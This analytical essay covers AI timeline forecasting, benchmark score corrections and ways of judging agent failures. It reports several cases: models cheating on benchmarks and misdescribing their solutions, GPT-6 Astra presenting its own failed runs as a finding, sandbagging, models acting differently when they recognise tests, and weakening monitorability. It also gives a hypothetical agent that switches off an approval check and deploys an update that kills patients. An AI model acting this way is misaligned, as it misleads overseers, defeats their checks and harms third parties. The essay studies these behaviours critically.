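The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060.

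The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task, even though occupations consist of tasks. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one commenter suggests that respondents hadn't thought carefully about the question, or that they expect people to want humans in some jobs, such as the priesthood, even if machines are better at them. The form of the question also affects the answers, as researchers who name the year in which an event becomes 50% likely tend to forecast earlier dates than those who estimate its probability by a fixed year.

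A survey result that shifts by seven decades when the question's wording changes from "task" to "occupation" is weak evidence about either date. The nearer forecasts are easier to check, and at least one was already out of date when the researchers made it. According to the same commenter, they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until 2025, though models could probably already do it in 2023.

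### Tournaments and standing panels

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI progress on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications. About 70% of the predictions were better than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over all possible outcomes.

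The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts answering questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. So far, 38 of the 172 questions have reached their resolution dates, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades the answers. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Brier scores treat each result as a yes-or-no question.

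| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups did much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But these four misses are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. The forecasters also weren't pessimistic about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 (superforecasters) or $3.50 (experts) per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

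Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

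In November and December 2025, LEAP's panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. The 2026 forecast was equivalent to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 reached the score expected for 2030 by solving about three more problems than the forecast for 2026.

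The next forecasting miss is harder to attribute to a small test. On 20 April 2026, the best time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months implies a doubling time of roughly seven months, the same as METR's original estimate from March 2025. METR had later measured a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023 (at 50% success), which would have given a forecast of 5.8 hours.

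In the same survey, the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The best models' 50% horizon was about a working week by November 2026. If their 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it is already roughly eight hours.

### A warning sign that had already appeared

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected judgments from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts were asked to suppose that AI had reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work.

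Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, checked existing models, they found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the virologists. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so this warning sign had appeared before the study came out.

The risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5%. The experts may have pictured the test result arriving in the 2030s along with many other advances, in which case the result alone was a weaker sign of risk than they assumed. Or they may have been right about what the ability would do and wrong only about when it would arrive. The study can't show which is true, and a year or two of events is too little to check a yearly risk of 1.5%. The study's more useful finding may be that the median expert thought safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA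 orders could together bring the risk back down to 0.4%. A government that had planned to introduce these measures by 2030 would have been years late.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 in March after correcting a bug. Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative even if the horizon was 12 hours, because ten months of progress were still to come.

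The error came from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, roughly the average since 2019. That rate turns 5 hours into 20, and Cotra added a little in case progress had sped up. The doubling time since 2024 was 118 days, which would have given 43 hours. The doubling time during 2025 alone was about three and a half months, which would have given 54. Cotra also counted from January instead of November, when the five-hour model came out, and so missed a month of growth. Cotra now thinks the last year of data would have been a better guide than the last seven.

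Cotra then guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, both forecasts look wrong. A horizon of 40 hours is at the upper edge of the January range and well short of 100. Extending the 2025 trend gives 54 hours, which is proportionally closer than either forecast, though METR has since changed its tasks.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning a company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by only a quarter. If this doesn't happen, the forecast will score 0.01.

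### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

People who follow AI closely have also expected too much. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that respondents to an annual forecasting survey for 2025 predicted a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, but the best score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. The 2026 survey, which AI Futures Project announced in January, covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. Its questions resolve at the end of December.

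Lifland and Kokotajlo were mainly grading their own scenario. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described, month by month, how AI might come to automate its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted yearly revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the figure reached about $20 billion. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August 2026 they had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

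The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% comes mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors themselves estimate that the speedup AI gave to research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of what they had predicted. The criticism is fair and shows how much an overall grade depends on what goes into the average.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought it plausible that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that this jump did not happen and that GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt then concluded that AI could fully automate AI research before 2028 only if a breakthrough broke the trend. In 2026 Greenblatt came to expect faster progress, and *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify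 SWE tasks* predicts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

Company leaders and famous scientists have a poor forecasting record, at least in a small sample. The website AI Forecast Ledger tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only the one about Olympiad gold came true. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code that year, and Geoffrey Hinton thought in 2016 that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which the site also marks as wrong. But Lifland and Kokotajlo rate their own similar claim, that coding AIs would work more like employees that year, as fairly accurate. Neither claim included a test for judging it, so both grades are defensible.

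### What goes into a timeline model

A timeline model calculates a date from estimates of the quantities that determine it, whereas survey respondents give a date directly. If the model's forecast fails, its makers can look for the input that was wrong. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, known as Bio Anchors, used the brain to estimate how much computing a human-level AI might need, and then estimated when developers could afford that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a revision moved the model's median date from 2053 to 2043, which now also seems late. It adds that a later review found the model had underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

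AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the best-known current model. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the model has three inputs, and in August 2026 AI Futures Project gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for each:

- AI currently makes the company's engineers 2 times as fast. This factor is called the uplift.
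- The uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

The first two inputs are very uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A METR experiment measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A starting uplift of 1.2 with the same five-month doubling time gives a date of about May 2029.

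The full model makes three estimates of the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons. The revenue estimate uses the past relationship between a leading company's sales and Epoch AI's capability index, in which sales have grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to research, and combines the three results using weights that each author chooses.

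All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be more confident. But the same people guessed the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the inputs were independent. They tried not to look at the results while guessing, but admit that they may have favoured their existing views. Eli Lifland also saw one set of results before choosing some of the inputs.

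The forecasters also use their own judgment to adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% because the model's forecast seemed too confident. The published forecast therefore partly reflects the judgment of three people.

### The revision of November 2026

Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and changed little in August. Then METR published its assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speedup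 that large by November below 4%.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 some AI will be better than top experts at nearly all mental work.

Their calculations disagree by more than a year. Extending recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, gives a median of July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own speedup gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027, but only after discarding every simulated run in which AI's speedup in November doesn't match 1.7. Under the August settings, this leaves fewer than one run in 25, and those runs have unusual inputs. In the median remaining run,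 AI already had the research taste of an average human researcher by September 2026. Requiring the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May as well makes the dates later.

The result also depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. METR's range for Anthropic's pace runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and the same calculation gives a speedup from AI of about 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. With a speedup of 1.2, the August model would have needed much less revision.

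Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI caused most of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Leaving this cause open is a serious gap in the argument, because a company would probably give more compute to researchers who had become more productive.

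Tadepalli also distrusts the speedups that employees report. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the latest models, which Tadepalli converts to a speedup of about 1.3 times. But that question compared the latest models with the older GPT-5.2, so the figure leaves out the speedup that GPT-5.2 already gave over having no AI.

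Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in everything. Many sceptics think progress in other fields will have to wait for data that can only come from the outside world. METR's assessment has no bearing on that dispute, so it should not have changed their minds.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though, not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The AI Futures group wants a slowdown, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support limits on pretraining loss as part of it. The group's policy position is a reason to check its published inputs, but doesn't make them wrong.

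### When judgment improves on a trend

People have rarely beaten a simple extrapolation when forecasting a quantity with a steady record over a year or two. Experts who have missed on AI have often extrapolated too, but from outdated trends. Cotra worked from a seven-year average, and LEAP's median matched a doubling time that METR had already revised. In such cases, relying on judgment only delays the response to public data. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many people revised their views after METR's assessment, when they could have done so months earlier from what Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed.

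Judgment can improve a forecast when the forecaster knows of a cause that the past data don't yet reflect, such as a new training method, but it is hard to predict when that cause will take effect. Greenblatt had a good reason to expect a jump in 2025, but the jump didn't come. A forecaster with such a reason should move some probability away from the trend but keep most of it on the trend until the data start to change.

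Conditional questions, such as how much a given ability would raise the risk of an epidemic, also require judgment. AI systems may eventually help with these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that their skill on conditional ones is still unclear. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots in a Metaculus contest, but by a margin far too small to be significant.

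Finally, forecasters can consider whether the measurement will happen at all. In the earlier question about an 80-hour horizon by 30 April 2027, models starting from 40 hours in late November would reach 80 hours in mid-March if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, in early April if it doubles every 4.3 months, and in late June if it doubles every seven. Only the two faster rates meet the deadline, so a forecaster who gives them a combined weight of 75% would start with a 75% probability. But METR has struggled to find long enough tasks, and the companies may hold back their best models. If the forecaster sees a 70% chance that METR publishes a usable result in time, the probability falls to about 53%.

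## Correcting test scores for what the tests miss

Trend lines, capability indexes and expert forecasts all rest on measured scores. A score can understate what a model is capable of or overstate what it achieves in practice, and any forecast built on it inherits the error. An error that stays the same from one model to the next mostly shifts the predicted date, but one that changes also distorts the apparent pace of progress, even after testers have fixed the problem.

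Suppose a developer's best model could score 50% on a benchmark last year, but testers used poor tools and recorded only 43%. This year its successor can score 60%, and testers measure that correctly. On the logistic scale, the recorded improvement is 0.69 instead of 0.41. Extending the true trend for two more years gives a score of 77%, while extending the recorded trend gives 86%.

The right correction also depends on how the score will be used. Someone judging what a determined attacker could do with a model needs to know its best performance under good conditions, while an employer deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know its ordinary performance, so the same score can be too low for the first purpose and too high for the second.

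### Scores that are too low

Weak elicitation is the most familiar cause of a low score. The testers may write a confusing prompt, provide clumsy tools or stop the model before it has finished. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which the tester was an AI. Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a model had answered correctly in half of the remaining runs, its score would have been 39% overall but 50% on the runs that finished. Even the 50% would be hard to interpret, because the runs that hit the limit were probably on harder questions.

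Extra attempts can raise a score considerably. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, which requires a model to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached 96% within four attempts if the tasks had been equally hard for it and its attempts independent, so most of its failures were on tasks it failed on all four attempts. A forecaster should count the gain from retries only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

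Problems with the surrounding software can be hard to separate from a model's own limits. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a pre-release exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's ability. Better software might therefore improve the results without changing the model. But Anthropic also found persistent errors of judgment, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work, and better software is less likely to fix those.

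Safeguards can lower scores too. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A test of Fable in those fields measures its safeguards as well as its ability. Testers handle refusals differently. When Fable 5.1 refused a question on a medical benchmark, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5.1's reported score of 58.1% partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

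A model may also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Sandbagging is harder to correct for than a bad prompt because the error may be largest on the dangerous abilities that evaluators most want to measure. Inconsistent results, such as failures on tasks similar to ones the model has passed, are a reason to investigate but don't prove intent.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance recommends that evaluators prompt all the models they compare in the same way, repeat tests with varied prompts, and check whether low scores come from refusals or sandbagging. They should test the model the developer will release, or one very similar to it. They should also keep a version with fewer safety restrictions, because outsiders may find ways around the restrictions on the public one. They should put as much effort into elicitation as a realistic adversary could.

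The guidance also says that a correct result can go out of date. People often find better prompts and tools soon after a release, so a model that fails a test at launch might pass it months later with the same weights. Evaluators should therefore leave a margin for better techniques or treat the result as valid for a limited time. The guidance gives no figure for either, so developers have a lot of discretion over both.

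Even excellent elicitation can't show how capable a model is if the tasks are too easy. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

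### Scores that are too high

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers have reached the model, either in its training data or during the test. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. People often spread the answers unintentionally, in academic papers and blog posts that discuss the benchmark.

ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws may have appeared in GPT-6 Astra's training data, so OpenAI checked the model's results with a second version built from flaws of the previous three months.

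| Model | Original ExploitBench | Version with recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 78.5% still overstated its success rate on recent flaws by a factor of 14. The original test also hid much of the progress between the two models, because GPT-6 Astra had reached the maximum score. On the recent flaws, Astra scored seven times as high as Sol.

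Fresh questions are only a partial defence when the model can search the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Those runs showed a rather impressive ability, but not the one the benchmark was designed to test.

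Cheating inflates benchmark scores just as it inflates time horizons. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a self-described very tentative forum post, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. peralice at first thought the graders had flagged honest runs by mistake, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded reasonable, but the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code. Reviewers who rely on a model's own account of its work will therefore undercount cheating.

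Errors in both directions can affect the same result. Suppose a model completes half of its 40-hour tasks, which gives it a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, but reviewers find that it cheated on one-fifth of those successes. Its honest success rate is 40%. If β is 0.6, as in the earlier time-horizon example, and the whole curve shifts by the same amount, the horizon falls to 25 hours. If better tools would raise the honest success rate to 55%, the horizon would be about 50 hours. These figures are one doubling apart, or 3.6 months of progress at the recent pace. Both are reasonable, because the 25-hour figure describes the model as tested and the 50-hour figure describes what a skilled user could get from it.

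Sometimes the benchmark itself is flawed. Epoch AI has begun to review published benchmarks. In a batch of eight, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Developers' reporting choices can also inflate scores. The GPT-6 Astra announcement gives each model's best score across its effort settings, which control how long it reasons. This is a fair way to estimate a maximum, but it favors lucky results. If four settings have the same true score and each measurement is typically off by two points, the best of the four will be about two points too high on average.

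### Tests on real work

Real jobs are less clearly specified than most benchmark tasks, and often require a worker to find the relevant background, guess what a colleague would want and notice when a result looks wrong. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a model will do at work, even without contamination or cheating.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in five categories, including graphic design and research planning, and graded the results by the standards it uses for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In a November test of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

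A model that scores 65% may rarely complete a whole job. Suppose a task has 12 requirements, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. It would meet all 12 less than 1% of the time, and it would need a 94% chance on each to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real successes and failures tend to cluster, so complete success is less rare than this calculation implies. Still, Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every October submission if an employee had handed it in.

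The models did better on well-defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

This is strong evidence that high index scores don't guarantee acceptable work, but weak evidence about how large the shortfall is elsewhere. The tasks come from one small research institute, and work passes if it meets the institute's own standards. There are also only 11 tasks, so if scores typically vary by 20 points from task to task, the average is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

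Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates its chart-making. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate progress. The number of removed tasks would then be a useful measure of progress too.

Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people, but METR had trouble doing this with software developers. An early trial, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to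 $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

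The speedup is sensitive to when the Fable group caught up. It would have been 2.1 if the group had caught up half an hour earlier and 1.6 if half an hour later. The figure also comes from a single task with an easily measured result, and METR published it only as a research note.

The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with having no AI. A whole research project also wouldn't necessarily go 1.8 times as fast. If work of this kind takes up half of a project's time and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes about 1.3 times as fast. A forecaster who used 1.8 as the research speedup in a timeline model would be assuming that nothing else limits the researchers' speed.

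### When a model recognises a test

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, whereas Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of the model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. If a model recognises a safety evaluation and behaves differently because of it, the result may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

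Test awareness seems to be increasing in Anthropic's models. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

Suppose an evaluator runs 500 test cases and sees no misbehaviour. If all 500 are good evidence about real use, the true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the model suspects a test in all but 20 cases, and only those 20 count as evidence, the upper end rises to 14%, and the true rate could be even higher if those 20 aren't typical of real use.

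However, the model may behave the same way in the other 480, so a high rate of recognition doesn't show that recognition changed its behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic reports much more about recognition than about its effect, and found little or no estimate of the size or direction of that effect. Without such an estimate, a forecaster can widen the range of a prediction but doesn't know which way to move it.

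The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

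peralice got a different result by adding one line to a task on which the models often cheated, stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results may be compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. They come from only one test environment, but they show that a correction estimated for one model may not work for its successor.

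A better way to correct test scores is to compare each new model's test results with its decisions in similar real situations, which OpenAI has started to do. This can't help with a forecast made before release, when there is little or no real use to compare. Rare and severe misbehaviour may also be missing from both sets of data. Models in real use are also getting harder to observe. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening in the institute's tests before release.

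### What outsiders see, and when

Public scores can also be out of date when they appear. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September but published its summary 47 days later, on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best horizon grows by about a third in that time. The lag is at least 47 days, because Anthropic had the model before METR finished testing it.

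METR's September 2026 summary on Claude Opus 5.5 came out one day before the date of the Mythos 5.2 observations. Anyone who used it to update a forecast was using new public information, but METR and Anthropic already had results for another model. On 5 November, four days before the release, METR's assessment of Anthropic's research discussed the same early version of Mythos 5.2 under the name "Model 3 Early".

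METR tested Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's API and also had some information from the company, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The main evidence from its own testing was a strong result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a popular competition in AI research. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development but thought it unlikely.

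Outside evaluators are also relying more on what developers tell them. In June, METR based its judgment of Mythos 5 on its own tests, background knowledge and a small amount of additional information from Anthropic. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR's main evidence included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR used its own tests, run over ten business days, as supporting evidence. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summaries of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, though METR approved the final text. Such evaluations are earlier and better informed than any the public can do, but they are a less independent check on the company's measurements.

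Even for the later and much deeper assessment of Anthropic's research, METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, though it interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

A forecaster can partly correct for the delay by recording both when a developer or evaluator first tested a model and when the public got it. A trend drawn through release dates predicts what people will be able to use, but the best model inside a company will usually be more capable. If developers start holding back their best models for longer, the public trend will flatten even if their internal models keep improving as fast as before.

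## Criteria for calling a failure consequential

Forecasters need to choose a criterion for which failures matter before a failure happens, because even a well-corrected forecast of a model's abilities doesn't provide one. People arguing about whether an incident was serious often conflate how often the model fails, how bad the outcome was, how bad it could have been, and why the model failed.

### Frequency, outcome, potential and cause

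An agent that rarely fails can still have more costly failures overall than one that fails often. Suppose a bookkeeping agent gets one job in 100 wrong, and each mistake costs $100 to fix. An agent that runs a chemical plant gets only one job in 100,000 wrong, but each mistake costs $1 million. The plant agent fails one-thousandth as often, but its failures cost an average of $10 per job, compared with $1 for the bookkeeping agent.

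How much harm a failure causes depends partly on luck. If an agent deletes a database that a technician happened to copy an hour earlier, little harm results, but nobody should count on having a recent copy next time. Judging failures by the harm they could have caused would count too many as consequential, because people can imagine almost any failure ending in disaster. A reasonable compromise is to identify what prevented the harm and estimate how likely it is to work again. For example, software that blocks every deletion until a second person approves it would probably stop the next mistaken deletion too.

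A failure may result from error, misuse or disobedience. In an error, the model tries to do what its user asked and gets it wrong. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the model helps. In disobedience, the model does something its developer or user has forbidden, such as switching off a safety check to finish a job. A failure can have more than one of these causes. For example, if an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the attacker has misused the agent and the agent has made an error.

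The cause of a failure affects what to expect next. Testers can roughly estimate how often a model makes accidental errors by running it on many similar tasks. The amount of misuse depends on how many people want to do harm and what other tools they could use. Disobedience casts doubt on the other safeguards, since a model that has switched off one check may switch off another. A small case of disobedience can therefore deserve more attention than a typing mistake that does more damage.

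### The dimensions of severity

In one hypothetical failure, a company maintains the dispatch software for 30 ambulance services in California, New York and Spain. It tells an AI agent to install an update on a test server and wait for an engineer's approval before touching any live system. The approval program keeps crashing, so the agent switches it off and installs the update on all 30 live systems. The update sends some emergency calls to the wrong ambulance station. Nobody notices for five hours, because the screens show every call as assigned. An engineer then restores the old version in 20 minutes. Two patients, one of them in Spain, die because ambulances come late, nine others suffer lasting injuries, and the total cost is $40 million.

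The size of the harm is the easiest dimension to state, but even it mixes lives with money. Reversibility is harder to state because it must apply to the harm, not just the action. The engineer completely undid the agent's action in 20 minutes, but nobody can undo the deaths. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a similar test. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if, among other conditions, the severe harm would be immediate or would have no feasible remedy.

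Harm to third parties is worse than the same harm to the company, because the patients never agreed to rely on an agent and could not take precautions against it. A company may reasonably risk its own records. Harm spread across many people is also harder to add up, since each victim sees only a small part of it.

The time it takes to detect a failure often determines how much harm it does. If the update misdirected 12 calls an hour, it misdirected 64 in the five hours and 20 minutes before the engineer restored the old version. If someone had noticed after ten minutes, it would have misdirected six.

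The last criterion is whether someone could have intervened. A person can do so only if they know what is happening, have enough time and have the power to stop it. The ambulance company required an engineer's approval so that someone could intervene, but the agent removed that step, and the engineer didn't know there was a reason to act.

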